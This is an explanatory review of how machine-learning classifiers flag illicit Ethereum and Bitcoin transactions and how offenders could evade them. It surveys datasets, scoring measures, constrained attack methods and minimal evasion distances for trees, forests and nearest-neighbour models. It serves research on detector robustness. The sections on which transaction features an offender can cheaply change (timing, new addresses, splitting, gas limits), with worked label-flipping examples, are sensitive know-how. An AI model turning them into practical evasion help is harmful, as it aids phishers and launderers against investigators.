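# Adversarial robustness of machine-learning classifiers for illicit blockchain transactions

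## How machine-learning classifiers label blockchain transactions as illicit

A blockchain is a ledger of payments shared by many computers. Anyone can read every entry on Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two best-known blockchains. Researchers and analytics companies use these public records to train machine-learning classifiers, which learn from labelled past transactions to sort new ones into classes such as "benign" and "phishing". In this literature, a transaction is illicit if its label ties it to phishing, a scam, money laundering or another crime. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier still labels transactions correctly when someone changes them to cause an error.

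TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics company, estimates in its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) that illicit wallets received USD 158 billion in 2025, up from USD 64.5 billion the year before. This was 1.2% of the volume the company could attribute. It considers the figure a minimum because investigators often link an address to a crime only after a delay. Sanctioned entities received USD 93 billion of the money, so phishing and scams account for much less than the full total. Transparency International U.S. (2026) treats such private-sector totals as "directional rather than definitive", which seems right.

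### What a transaction records

An Ethereum transaction moves ether, the ledger's currency, from one address to another, or runs a smart contract, which is a program stored on the ledger. The record holds the value transferred and the addresses of the sender and receiver, which are long strings of characters with no names attached. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, and the record includes the sender's limit on the gas the transaction may use and the price per unit. An input field carries any extra data, usually instructions for a contract. A counter called the nonce prevents the network from processing a transaction more than once.

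Other entries come from the block, the batch of transactions in which the network confirms the payment. These are the block's number, which gives its place in the chain, and its timestamp. The sender does not write either of them directly. In general, an offender can alter some entries far more easily than others.

Bitcoin does not keep account balances. A Bitcoin transaction spends the outputs of earlier transactions and creates new ones, so it can have several input addresses and several output addresses. Elmougy and Liu (2023) point out in *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network* that when a model flags a Bitcoin transaction, the flag alone does not identify which address is responsible.

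### From payment to alert

Before a classifier can catch payments to a phisher's address, somebody must label past payments of that kind. The evidence for these labels comes from outside the ledger. TRM Labs says it ties addresses to crimes using law enforcement actions, sanctions designations, court proceedings and open-source reporting. *The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (Sarkhosh, Maroof and Barradas, 2025) reports that analytics firms and regulators also keep databases of flagged addresses, and describes such off-ledger data as fragmented and variable in quality. A "benign" label may therefore mean only that nobody has reported the address yet.

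The next step is feature extraction, which turns a raw transaction into features, the numbers or categories given to the classifier. Much of the evidence on robustness comes from experiments in *Evaluating the Vulnerability of ML-Based Ethereum Phishing Detectors to Single-Feature Adversarial Perturbations* (Alghuried, Alkinoon and colleagues, 2025). Alghuried and colleagues convert the input field from hexadecimal to a number, encode the addresses, put every time into Unix format (seconds since 1970), and fill gaps with default values. Many pipelines also rescale the features, for example so that each runs from 0 to 1, because transfer amounts and timestamps otherwise differ by many orders of magnitude.

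Training then fits the model to the labelled examples. Alghuried and colleagues train on 80% of their data and test on the remaining 20%. The trained model gives the visitor's two-ether payment a score or a class, and a payment that scores above a chosen threshold is flagged.

The academic studies mostly stop there. In commercial practice, an alert goes to somebody who can act on it, typically an exchange, where customers turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. In TRM Labs' Beacon Network, law enforcement agents flag addresses and exchanges get an immediate warning. Human reports trigger these warnings, not a classifier's scores, but the example suggests why a missed flag matters, because without a warning the exchange has no prompt to look more closely before the money moves on.

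Classifying transactions differs from classifying accounts, though the two are often conflated. A transaction classifier uses the fields of one payment, while an account classifier uses totals and patterns across everything an address has sent and received. Opening an Ethereum account generally requires no identity check, so one offender can run many accounts. Work on account detection, such as *R-NTN*, a method for finding phishing accounts, relies instead on patterns in the accounts' public transactions.

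Researchers can derive transaction labels from account labels, or the reverse. In *Phishing in Wonderland*, a paper for the February 2026 NDSS security symposium, Alghuried and Mohaisen count any transaction that a phishing account initiates as a phishing transaction. Elmougy and Liu do the reverse and label a Bitcoin address illicit if it takes part in at least one illicit transaction. This rule can put the address of a victim or an unwitting counterparty in the illicit class.

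### The algorithms

A decision tree (DT) applies a sequence of threshold tests to a transaction's features until it reaches a class. One test might compare the transaction's value with a fixed amount, and the next might compare its timestamp with a fixed date. Training consists of choosing the tests that best separate the labelled examples.

A random forest (RF) is a large set of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each tree votes for a class, and the forest outputs the class with the most votes, so a mistake made by only one tree usually doesn't change the result.

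K-nearest neighbours (KNN) does little more in training than store the examples. For a new transaction, it measures the distance to the stored examples, feature by feature, and assigns the majority class among the *k* closest. Rescaling the features matters a good deal because a feature with very large values would otherwise dominate the distance.

Boosted trees also combine many trees, but training builds them one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. LightGBM is a fast, widely used implementation, which Alghuried and Mohaisen use on account data.

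A graph neural network (GNN) uses the network of payments as well as the features. It combines the features of each account or transaction with those of its direct neighbours, and repeats this step so that the final decision includes information from several payments away. Alghuried and Mohaisen acknowledge that the leading GNN detectors are highly accurate but find them harder to interpret and audit, which is one reason they test simpler models.

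### The datasets

Most experiments on Ethereum use two transaction datasets. One is Eth-PSD, which Kabla and colleagues introduced in 2022 for distinguishing phishing transactions from benign ones. In the attack studies, it has 23,472 transactions, 15,989 benign and 7,483 phishing. Those studies present this as the whole dataset, but the total is almost exactly one fifth of 117,359, the size of Eth-PSD after its creators duplicated phishing records to balance the classes. The studies are therefore probably using the 20% test portion, which would probably contain duplicated records that affect how far the results can be trusted.

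The second dataset, from Al-Emari and colleagues, sorts 71,250 transactions into several classes. It has 57,000 benign transactions, 11,143 labelled as scamming, 3,106 as phishing, and one as a fake ICO (initial coin offering, a sale of newly created tokens). Alghuried and colleagues report the benign share as 79.28%, but their own counts give 80.0%, and their percentages for the three large classes sum to only 99.11%, so the counts are safer to use. The dataset also has fields recording whether the sender or receiver is a known scam address, which nearly gives the classifier the label.

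CTD, from Chen and colleagues, is a graph of Ethereum accounts. Each account has eight features: the numbers of incoming, outgoing and total transactions, the three corresponding amounts, the number of distinct neighbours, and the inverse of the number of transactions. Only 1,157 of the 2,973,382 accounts are labelled as phishing. This proportion is far closer to what a detector would face in practice than the one-third in Eth-PSD.

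The standard dataset for Bitcoin is Elliptic, released in 2019. It contains 203,769 transactions, divided into 49 time steps and linked by 234,355 payment flows. About 2% are labelled illicit and 21% licit, and the rest are unlabelled. Each transaction has 166 features: the time step, 93 that describe the transaction itself, and 72 that summarise its immediate neighbours in the graph. Elmougy and Liu extended the dataset to create Elliptic++, adding 17 features per transaction and a table of 822,942 wallet addresses with 56 features each. A later release, Elliptic2, labels whole groups of connected addresses instead of single transactions.

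| Dataset | Ledger | One row is | Rows | Labelled illicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth-PSD, as used in the attack studies | Ethereum | a transaction | 23,472 | 7,483 (31.9%) |
| Al-Emari multi-class set | Ethereum | a transaction | 71,250 | 14,250 (20.0%) |
| CTD | Ethereum | an account | 2,973,382 | 1,157 (0.04%) |
| Elliptic | Bitcoin | a transaction | 203,769 | 4,545 (2.2%) |
| Elliptic++, address table | Bitcoin | an address | 822,942 | 14,266 (1.7%) |

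### How to read the scores

Every measure of a classifier starts from four counts. True positives (TP) are illicit transactions that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are illicit ones that it misses. False positives (FP) are benign transactions that it flags by mistake, and true negatives (TN) are benign ones that it leaves alone. From these follow:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all decisions that are correct.
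- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged transactions that are truly illicit.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly illicit transactions that the classifier flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

Accuracy is the figure that papers quote most readily, but it can mislead badly. A program that labels every transaction benign is right on 15,989 of the 23,472 transactions in Eth-PSD (68%) and 57,000 of the 71,250 in the Al-Emari set (80%), yet its recall for illicit transactions is zero on both. These percentages are the majority baselines, and any accuracy reported on either dataset should be compared with them. For instance, a classifier that still scores 82% on the Al-Emari set under attack would be only two percentage points more accurate than this program.

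Recall matters most for catching crime. Elmougy and Liu argue that classifying an illicit transaction as licit is far worse than the reverse, and that designers should accept some loss of precision to avoid it. Their best random forest on the Elliptic++ transactions reached 98.6% precision and 72.7% recall. Nearly all the transactions it flagged were illicit, but it missed more than a quarter of the illicit ones, even with no one trying to fool it.

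When a model distinguishes several illicit classes, recall for the phishing class counts only the phishing transactions that it labels as phishing. A phishing transaction labeled as a scam counts as a miss, although an exchange would still receive a warning. The relevant measure of evasion is the share of illicit transactions that the model labels as benign, which can be much lower than the share it misclassifies.

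The remaining measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen illicit case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When illicit cases are rare, a classifier can have a good AUC and still detect them poorly. Alghuried and Mohaisen ran a decision tree on a sample of 40,000 CTD accounts, 135 of them phishing, and got an AUC of 0.89. Recall was 0.10 and precision was 0.25, so the tree found about one phishing account in ten, and three out of four of its flags were wrong. Labeling every account in the sample benign would have given 99.7% accuracy.

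### Evasion

An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that a trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. In the example above, an attacker would change the amount, time or address of the phisher's payment so that its score fell below the threshold. Such a change is called a perturbation, and the changed input is an adversarial example. The idea predates the neural networks now associated with it. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to 2004 work on spam filters, which showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could defeat a simple classifier while leaving the message readable.

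In a poisoning attack, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it, the attacker interferes with the training stage, for example by inserting or modifying training samples, and the model learns incorrect patterns. To poison a phishing detector, an attacker would need to get misleading transactions into its future training data, whereas evasion requires changing only the transaction being classified. Alghuried and his co-workers used evasion attacks in their studies of Ethereum phishing detectors.

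Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture and settings. Few real offenders would know this much, but researchers assume it to measure the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and see its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two.

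Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker, who has no access to the model, knows what task it performs and must have some idea which kinds of change could affect its features. Such an attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data and test changes against it. Access to similar data is a more plausible assumption for public ledgers than for a bank's records, because anyone can read the raw transactions and researchers have published several of the labelled datasets.

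## Which transaction features an offender can change, and at what cost

An offender whose payment would trigger an alert needs a different payment that does the same job and that the classifier labels benign. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, state the problem for data held in tables:

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in F(x, y), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε

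Here x is the original transaction as a list of features, y is its true label, and x′ is the changed version. The classifier gives x′ the score f(x′). The loss ℓ measures how far that score is from the true label, so a large loss means a confident mistake. The feasible set F(x, y) contains every version the attacker can produce. The function c gives the cost of changing x to x′, and ε is the attacker's budget.

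Research on images uses nearly the same formula, but with a distance in place of the cost, because the altered picture has to look unchanged to a person. Kireev and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for tabular data. Their example is a fraud detector with two features, the amount and the device. Nobody can say whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is "imperceptible", and a fraudster may be willing to go from $200 to $2,000, which anyone would notice. The real limits are money and effort. The cost can also depend on direction, as when a number is easier to raise than to lower, and this matters a good deal on a ledger.

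An attacker's budget can differ between crimes. Kireev and colleagues define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least τ. If the gain g(x) from a payment is fixed, the budget for that payment is g(x) − τ. A thief moving a million dollars will therefore accept fees and delays that would wipe out the profit on fifty dollars. The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a classifier that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs.

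### Editing a row or sending a transaction

In most experiments, a researcher changes a number in a table and reruns the classifier, but an offender has no access to that table. The sender signs each transaction with a private key, and changing a signed field requires a new signature. After confirmation, it is too late to change the transaction, because each block contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the one before. As the ethereum.org page *Blocks* explains, altering one past block would invalidate every later one. The offender can only send a different valid transaction from the start, and the defender's software then computes a whole new row from it.

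Security researchers call the space of possible feature rows the feature space and the space of real objects the problem space. The distinction is well developed in work on phishing websites, where the object is a web page and the features are quantities such as the length of its address. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024), which extends the earlier *SpacePhish*, distinguishes three places where an attacker might make a change. The easiest to change is the website itself, which the phisher owns. An attacker with access to the detector's preprocessing could make it record a 40-character address as 20 characters long, though the result would still have to pass the detector's integrity checks. An attacker who could write to the model's input after those checks could enter a length of zero, which no real website has.

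That last case illustrates what Yuan and colleagues, following Pierazzi and colleagues, call the "inverse mapping problem", in which a change to the features may correspond to no real object. Yuan and colleagues reply that the problem disappears if the attacker has broken into the detector, and that some feature edits do match real websites. The second point also applies to payments, but the first is less persuasive there because an intruder in one exchange's monitoring system would not affect other companies' detectors, which compute their own features from the public ledger.

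The result can depend on whether an attack changes the raw input or the features computed from it. Yuan and colleagues tested 18 website detectors and found that easy, realistic changes to the page reduced detection by 3 to 10%, though some detectors were unaffected. When they changed both the page and the features, the detection rate could fall from 0.95 to 0.

### What the sender controls

The sender of a phishing payment is often the victim. In that case the offender chooses the receiving address and perhaps the request that appears in the victim's wallet, but the victim signs the transaction and may decide its amount and time. When the offender later moves the money, he or she is the sender and controls much more of the transaction. The discussion below assumes that the offender signs.

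The sender influences the timestamp and block number only indirectly, by choosing when to submit the transaction and how much to tip the validator who assembles the next block. According to the ethereum.org page *Gas and fees*, a transaction that offers too little may execute late or not at all. Ethereum produces at most one block per twelve-second slot, so an hour's delay moves the timestamp by 3,600 seconds and the block number by up to 300. The sender can only move the two together, and only forwards. Waiting adds no fees, but it gives investigators time to flag the address.

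The sender can set any value, as long as the account can cover it and the fee, but a smaller payment moves less of the offender's money. Splitting a payment keeps the total the same but adds transactions, each with its own fee. At the 0.000252 ether per simple transfer worked out in *Gas and fees*, ten transfers would cost 0.00252 ether, about 0.13% of a two-ether payment. That fee is trivial, but the split also changes the account's transaction count and leaves ten records instead of one.

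Anyone can create a new address at almost no cost. But the owner of a new sender address must fund it before it can pay anyone, and that payment links it to another account on the ledger. Its nonce also starts at zero. A new receiving address needs no funds in advance, although the offender will later have to move the money out of it. If the receiver is a smart contract, the sender can't simply substitute another address, because a different contract runs different code.

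The sender controls only some gas features. The protocol sets each block's base fee from how full the previous block was, and changes it by at most 12.5% per block. The sender chooses the tip and the gas limit. A simple transfer uses 21,000 gas, and the network rejects a lower limit. A higher limit costs nothing extra because the sender gets the unused gas back, so a classifier that relies on the limit is using a number the sender can choose almost at will. The gas used depends on the computation. Ethereum's developers can also revise the charges. Chowdhary (2026), in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, reports that an upgrade with new gas prices is due on a test network on December 15, 2026.

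How freely an offender can change the input data depends on the receiver. In a plain payment to a person's account, the field is optional and can hold anything. The ethereum.org page *Transactions* explains that in a call to a contract, the first four bytes select a function and the rest supply its arguments. In its example, a token transfer, the input data contains the real recipient and the amount. Putting random bytes there would redirect the tokens or make the call fail, and the sender pays for gas even if it fails.

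A neighbour count, the number of distinct addresses an account has dealt with, depends on the account's whole history. The owner can raise it by paying more addresses, at one fee each, but can lower it only by abandoning the account for a new one. Several other features have to change with it. In the CTD account data, total transactions equal incoming plus outgoing transactions, the amounts add up in the same way, and an account can't have more neighbours than transactions. Rerouting payments also changes the features of the accounts at the other end, which graph neural networks use when they classify the owner's account.

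### Prone, susceptible and resilient features

Alghuried and Mohaisen set out a threat model for Ethereum phishing. Their attacker can manipulate the timing of transactions, generate new addresses and coordinate other forms of evasion that need few resources, but can't alter confirmed blocks, modify validated transactions or influence the network's consensus. The attacker has to pay transaction fees, accept delays from low gas prices and find the resources to create addresses on a large scale. They don't quantify these burdens, so the model defines what the attacker can do without fixing ε. They also sort the features of published detectors into three classes.

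| Class | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Prone | Easy to change at low cost | Time, neighbours, number of transactions, transaction direction |
| Susceptible | Changeable under certain conditions | Amount, sender and receiver, balance, total amounts in and out, gas limit and fee, degree, contract input |
| Resilient | Hard or impossible to change because of the blockchain's rules | Block number, successful transactions |

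Their table covers twelve published detectors, which use prone features 16 times, susceptible features 38 times and resilient features three times. All twelve use at least one susceptible feature, and eleven use at least one prone feature. The resilient feature is the block number in all three cases. In the text, they also describe successful transactions as resilient, but the table marks them as prone for the one detector that uses them. Counting them as resilient would change the totals to 15 prone and four resilient.

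The block number belongs in the same class as the timestamp, which Alghuried and Mohaisen class as prone because a sender can choose when to submit a transaction. That choice also determines the block number. Both features are permanent once the block is confirmed, which is the argument for calling the block number resilient, but an evasion attack takes place before confirmation. In Alghuried and Mohaisen's data, the two features have a correlation of 0.99, and each has a correlation of 0.43 with the phishing label.

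Successful transactions have a similar weakness, because an account's owner can add new ones by making more payments, even though nobody can erase past ones. The distinction between the other two classes, susceptible and prone, is also unclear. Alghuried and Mohaisen define degree as the total transaction count of an address, which is nearly word for word their definition of the number of transactions, yet they class the first as susceptible and the second as prone. They also class the amount as susceptible, although the sender chooses it, because they expect anomaly detection to notice odd amounts. That is a judgement about the risk of getting caught, which would reduce the expected gain in Kireev and colleagues' framework.

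With the block number reclassified, the table has no resilient entries left. An offender can influence every feature it lists to some extent, though often only in one direction and only by changing something else too. Those two restrictions are probably more useful than the three labels for judging a detector. The history of an existing address is the hardest thing to change, but it protects a detector only to the extent that starting again with a new address is difficult. The more changeable features may also be the most informative, so whether detectors should drop them is a separate question.

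### How constrained attacks encode the rules

Researchers who attack other kinds of tabular data have built such rules into their attacks. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) lists the mutable features, which the attacker can change directly, then writes the relationships between features as formulas. In its loan data, for example, the monthly instalment has to follow from the loan amount, interest rate and term.

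Each formula becomes a penalty that is zero when a row satisfies the rule and grows as the violation gets larger. A rule a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and a rule a = b becomes |a − b|. For an Ethereum account, total transactions must equal incoming plus outgoing, so the penalty is |total − incoming − outgoing|. If an account has three incoming and five outgoing transactions, eight in all, raising only the outgoing count to nine gives a penalty of |8 − 3 − 9| = 4. The total must then rise to twelve for the penalty to return to zero. Formulas can also refer to a feature's original value, so a rule such as "no earlier than the original time" can be written in the same way.

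Simonetto and colleagues use the penalties in two attacks. The first, C-PGD, adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the features in the direction that raises the loss. C-PGD subtracts the penalties from the loss, so breaking a rule counts against a change. The second, MoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm. It starts from copies of the original row, which already obeys every rule, then mutates and recombines them and keeps the variants that do best on the classifier's score, the size of the change and the total penalty. MoEvA2 needs no gradient, so it also works on random forests.

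They compared these with standard attacks that ignore the rules, using PGD for neural networks and an earlier method, which they label Papernot, for random forests. The table gives the share of malicious test cases (or, for loans, rejected applications) on which each attack succeeded. In a feasible success, the altered case fools the model, obeys every rule and stays within the limit on how much it can change.

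| Data and model | Standard attack, ignoring rules | Standard attack, feasible | MoEvA2, feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 22.20% | 0% | 97.48% |
| Botnet traffic, neural network | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Loans, random forest | 11.86% | 0% | 41.51% |
| Botnet traffic, random forest | 13.02% | 0% | 5.41% |
| Malware, random forest | 51.99% | 0% | 39.30% |
| Phishing URLs, random forest | 11.25% | 8.50% | 31.89% |

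PGD, which ignores the rules that real traffic must follow, fooled the botnet-detection network every time, but only with traffic that could not exist. MoEvA2 fooled it every time with feasible traffic. A tester who used only PGD could have called the network defenceless on invalid evidence or, after discarding the impossible traffic, wrongly called it safe.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended this work to more than 200 neural-network models on five datasets, each with between 7 and 360 rules. A monitoring system in their setup rejects any input that breaks a rule. They found that ignoring the rules overstates robustness and leads developers to choose worse models. Under ordinary training, a model's robustness to attacks that ignored the rules had no relation to its robustness to attacks that obeyed them. None of the datasets comes from a blockchain, but there is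 no obvious reason why rankings of blockchain classifiers would be more reliable.

Writing the rules by hand takes expertise, so *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them from the data automatically. It looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that can't all be true of a pair of rows. It then searches for a low-effort change that fools the model and adjusts the result until it satisfies the constraints. Sheatsley and colleagues had earlier reported that attacks succeeded at most 60% of the time under automatically learned rules, and concluded that such rules make models more robust. *CaFA* succeeded 87.6% of the time with the same kind of rules and a better attack.

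For a ledger, one denial constraint would be that no transaction has both a later timestamp and a lower block number than another, which the protocol guarantees. Other rules mined from data could be accidents of the sample. For example, if the data covered only 2017 and 2018, a program might produce the rule that no transaction takes place in 2019. Since Ethereum's rules are public, it seems safer to write the basic ones by hand and use constraint mining to look for omissions.

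Alghuried and Mohaisen's experiments conflict with the timestamp rule. To simulate delays, they shuffled timestamps at random across the dataset or spread them evenly over the period. The model they tested also used the block number, but they changed only one feature at a time, so many of the altered rows pair a timestamp with a block from a different month. No valid transaction could produce these rows. Shuffling also gives some payments earlier timestamps, and it changes benign payments that an offender doesn't control.

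Random edits like these still show how much a trained classifier relies on a feature. If recall falls sharply when the timestamps are scrambled, the model was using them. If recall holds up, the block number may still carry the same information. A real delay changes both the timestamp and the block number, so it could reduce recall more than scrambling does. But real delays are usually much shorter than a random jump within a two-year window, so they could also reduce it less. The scrambled data doesn't show which effect is larger. Random edits also don't give an upper bound on the damage a deliberate attacker could do, because they don't search for the most damaging feasible change.

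## How small changes flip decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers

Whether a feasible change fools a classifier depends on where the boundary between its classes lies. Trees, forests and nearest-neighbour methods put that boundary in different places, even when they learn from the same data. In an invented example, an offender sends 1.98 ether at noon on 1 June 2018, and the correct label is "phishing". The training data covers one year and values from 0 to 10 ether.

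### One tree, one threshold

Suppose a small decision tree labels any payment above 2.00 ether benign. For the rest, it tests whether the payment came after noon on 1 May, and labels later payments phishing and earlier ones benign. This tree labels the invented payment phishing. Raising the payment's value by only 1.5%, to 2.01 ether, would send it down the other branch at the first test and change its label to benign. Cutting the value by 95%, to 0.10 ether, would not change the label.

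The size of a change therefore matters less than the distance to the nearest threshold that the offender can cross to get a different label. The time test in this tree could also give a benign label, but the payment would have to be made 31 days earlier, and a sender can only delay a payment.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact method for finding the smallest move that changes a tree's label. Each leaf, or end point, of a tree has a box, the set of feature ranges that lead to it. The method calculates how far the features must move to enter the box of each leaf with a different label, then takes the smallest distance. The invented tree has two benign leaves. The value must rise by just over 0.02 ether to reach one, and the time must fall by 31 days to reach the other. With each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these moves are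 0.002 and 0.085, so the first is smaller. The method's running time is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree.

Rescaling is needed here only to compare ether with days. It doesn't change the tree's decisions, because the thresholds move with the features.

### When voting protects

Suppose two forests have five trees each. In the first, four trees label a payment phishing if its value is at most 2.00, 2.05, 2.40 and 3.00 ether respectively, while the fifth uses only the time and labels this payment phishing. In the second, all five trees test the value, with thresholds of 2.00, 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02 ether.

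| Value of the payment (ether) | Phishing votes, varied trees | Phishing votes, similar trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1.98 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.03 | 4 | 0 |
| 2.10 | 3 | 0 |
| 2.50 | 2 | 0 |
| 3.10 | 1 | 0 |

The varied forest changes its label just above 2.40 ether, when the third tree switches. That is a rise of 0.42 ether, 21 times the rise that flips the single tree. The similar forest changes its label just above 2.01 ether, so its five trees give hardly more protection than one.

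To keep their trees different, random forests vary the training samples and choose each split from a random subset of the features. The trees may still be too similar. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (2018) reports that a few features appear in most of a forest's trees, which makes those features an easy target.

A formula in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) shows why adding more trees doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each of n trees flags an illicit payment with probability p, and every pair of trees has correlation λ. Dividing the formula by n² gives the variance of the share of trees that flag the payment:

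p(1 − p) × [λ + (1 − λ)/n]

If the trees are uncorrelated (λ = 0), the variance shrinks towards zero as the forest grows, but if λ is 0.5, even a very large forest keeps half the variance of a single tree. The formula describes ordinary errors. An attack on a feature that many trees use is probably more harmful, because it pushes those trees the same way at once.

Voting can also protect a forest when the changes that fool its individual trees are incompatible. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that test the same feature at thresholds of 10, 12 and 17. The input has the value 11, and the attacker can move it by at most 2. Lowering it to 10 fools the first tree and raising it above 12 fools the second, but no value does both, and the third threshold is out of reach. The forest keeps the right label because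 the attacker can fool only one tree at a time.

*Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) offers a stronger guarantee by dividing the features into 2b + 1 separate sets and training one tree on each. An attacker who changes b features can affect at most b trees, which leaves a majority of b + 1 untouched. Three trees would be enough against a change to one feature. On a ledger, however, delaying a transaction changes both the timestamp and the block number, so they would have to go in the same set or count as two changes. The guarantee also helps only if the untouched trees classify the transaction correctly, and each has fewer features to learn from.

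### Nearest neighbours and the choice of scale

KNN uses distances to stored examples rather than thresholds on single features. Suppose k is 1 and two stored examples lie near the invented payment. One is a phishing payment of 2.00 ether at 11:00 on 1 June, and the other is a benign payment of 8.00 ether at 13:00 on 2 June. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in value and time.

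With time in raw seconds, the payment is 3,600 from the phishing example and 90,000 from the benign one. If the offender waits a day (86,400 seconds), these distances swap and the label becomes benign. The payment and the benign example differ by about six ether, which adds only 0.005 to a distance of 3,600. To flip the original label by changing the value alone, the offender would have to send about 674 million ether, far more than exists.

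A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so after rescaling, the one-day delay is only about 0.003. The same gap in value is now 0.602.

| Time scale and moment of payment | Distance to phishing example | Distance to benign example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw seconds, original time | 3,600 | 90,000 | Phishing |
| Raw seconds, one day later | 90,000 | 3,600 | Benign |
| Rescaled, original time | 0.002 | 0.602 | Phishing |
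| Rescaled, one day later | 0.003 | 0.602 | Phishing |

Rescaling can still leave the features badly balanced, though. If the training data also included one transfer of 100,000 ether, the value range would be 10,000 times wider and the six-ether gap would shrink to 0.00006. Time would dominate the distance again, and the one-day delay would flip the label. Transfer amounts on a public ledger vary enough that this could happen in practice.

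In experiments by Alghuried and colleagues, shifting timestamps reduced KNN's performance more than that of the tree models, but changes in transaction value that severely degraded both tree models barely affected KNN. This pattern would occur if time dominated KNN's distance calculations. However, the researchers mention normalising the data, so there may be another cause.

### Addresses as numbers

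Encoding addresses as numbers gives them an order and a size that mean nothing. If a program numbers the addresses from 1 upwards, addresses 500 and 501 are next to each other, although they may have nothing in common. A decision tree can still use these numbers to isolate a known phisher. If the phisher's address is number 4,100, one test at 4,099.5 and another at 4,100.5 are enough. This amounts to memorising the address, and it fails as soon as the phisher uses another one.

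In KNN, address codes create arbitrary distances between addresses. If the codes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those of two unrelated addresses differ by a third on average, more than a hundred times the rescaled one-day delay. Suppose the phishing example above paid an address with code 0.90 and the benign example paid one with code 0.20. If the invented payment goes to a new address with code 0.75, the phishing example is nearer. If the new address has code 0.25 instead, the benign example is nearer, at a distance of 0.604 against 0.650 for the phishing example, and the label flips. Neither new address has any history, so the difference between their codes carries no information about crime.

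The encoding determines what happens to an address that never appeared in training. Some programs stop with an error, while others give all unseen addresses the same reserved code, so they all fall on the same side of every address threshold. Converting the hexadecimal string directly into a number gives each new address an essentially random value. Using a separate yes-or-no column for each known address avoids imposing a false order on addresses, but it needs thousands of columns, and a new address gets a "no" in all of them.

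Alghuried and colleagues suggest that their decision tree coped with changed addresses because trees handle categorical data well. That explanation doesn't work if each address was encoded as a single number, because the tree would then have been applying numeric thresholds to the addresses, not treating them as categories. The tree may have relied less on the addresses than the other models did.

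### The minimal evasion distance

The 0.02 ether for the single tree and the 0.42 ether for the varied forest are both minimal evasion distances. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, state the general problem, which in words and symbols is:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to label(x′) ≠ label(x)

The minimal evasion distance is the smallest d at which evasion is possible. The distance d can be the number of features changed (L0), the sum of the sizes of the changes (L1), the straight-line distance (L2) or the largest single change (L∞). If d measures the resources an attacker needs and x′ has to be feasible, an attacker with budget ε can succeed only if the minimal distance is at most ε.

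Their exact method relies on the fact that a forest's output can't change between two neighbouring thresholds, so there are only finitely many cases to compare, however many values a feature can take. The method has an on-off variable for every threshold test and another variable for every leaf. Linear constraints keep the tests consistent (a value below 2.00 is also below 2.05), make each tree end in exactly one leaf, and require the combined output to change. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers, then finds the combination with the smallest distance. For the varied forest above, it would find the interval just above 2.40 ether. Further constraints can link features, so in principle the method could also enforce the ledger's rules.

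Kantchelian and colleagues tested seven kinds of model on 100 images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6. The boosted trees and random forest had test errors of 0.25% and 0.20%, yet they were the easiest to evade under all four distance measures. This ranking may not hold for transactions, because ledger features can't vary independently the way pixels can.

The exact problem is NP-complete for forests, so no known method is fast on all of them. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the MILP method can take up to an hour for one example. The paper also shows why unequal costs matter, using an invented case with four data points in which a split that seems to resist attacks on three of the points resists them on only two once the costs are realistic.

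Later work has mostly looked for faster methods. The method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues picks one leaf from each tree so that all the boxes overlap and a single input can reach every chosen leaf. It merges the trees in small groups and can stop early with a lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial example exists. A successful attack gives only an upper bound, because a smaller change might also have worked. On boosted trees trained on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, the exact method took 68 minutes per example and found an average distance of 0.0028. The faster method took 1.3 seconds and gave a lower bound of 0.0022. A standard attack found 0.015, more than five times the exact distance, which greatly overestimates the model's robustness.

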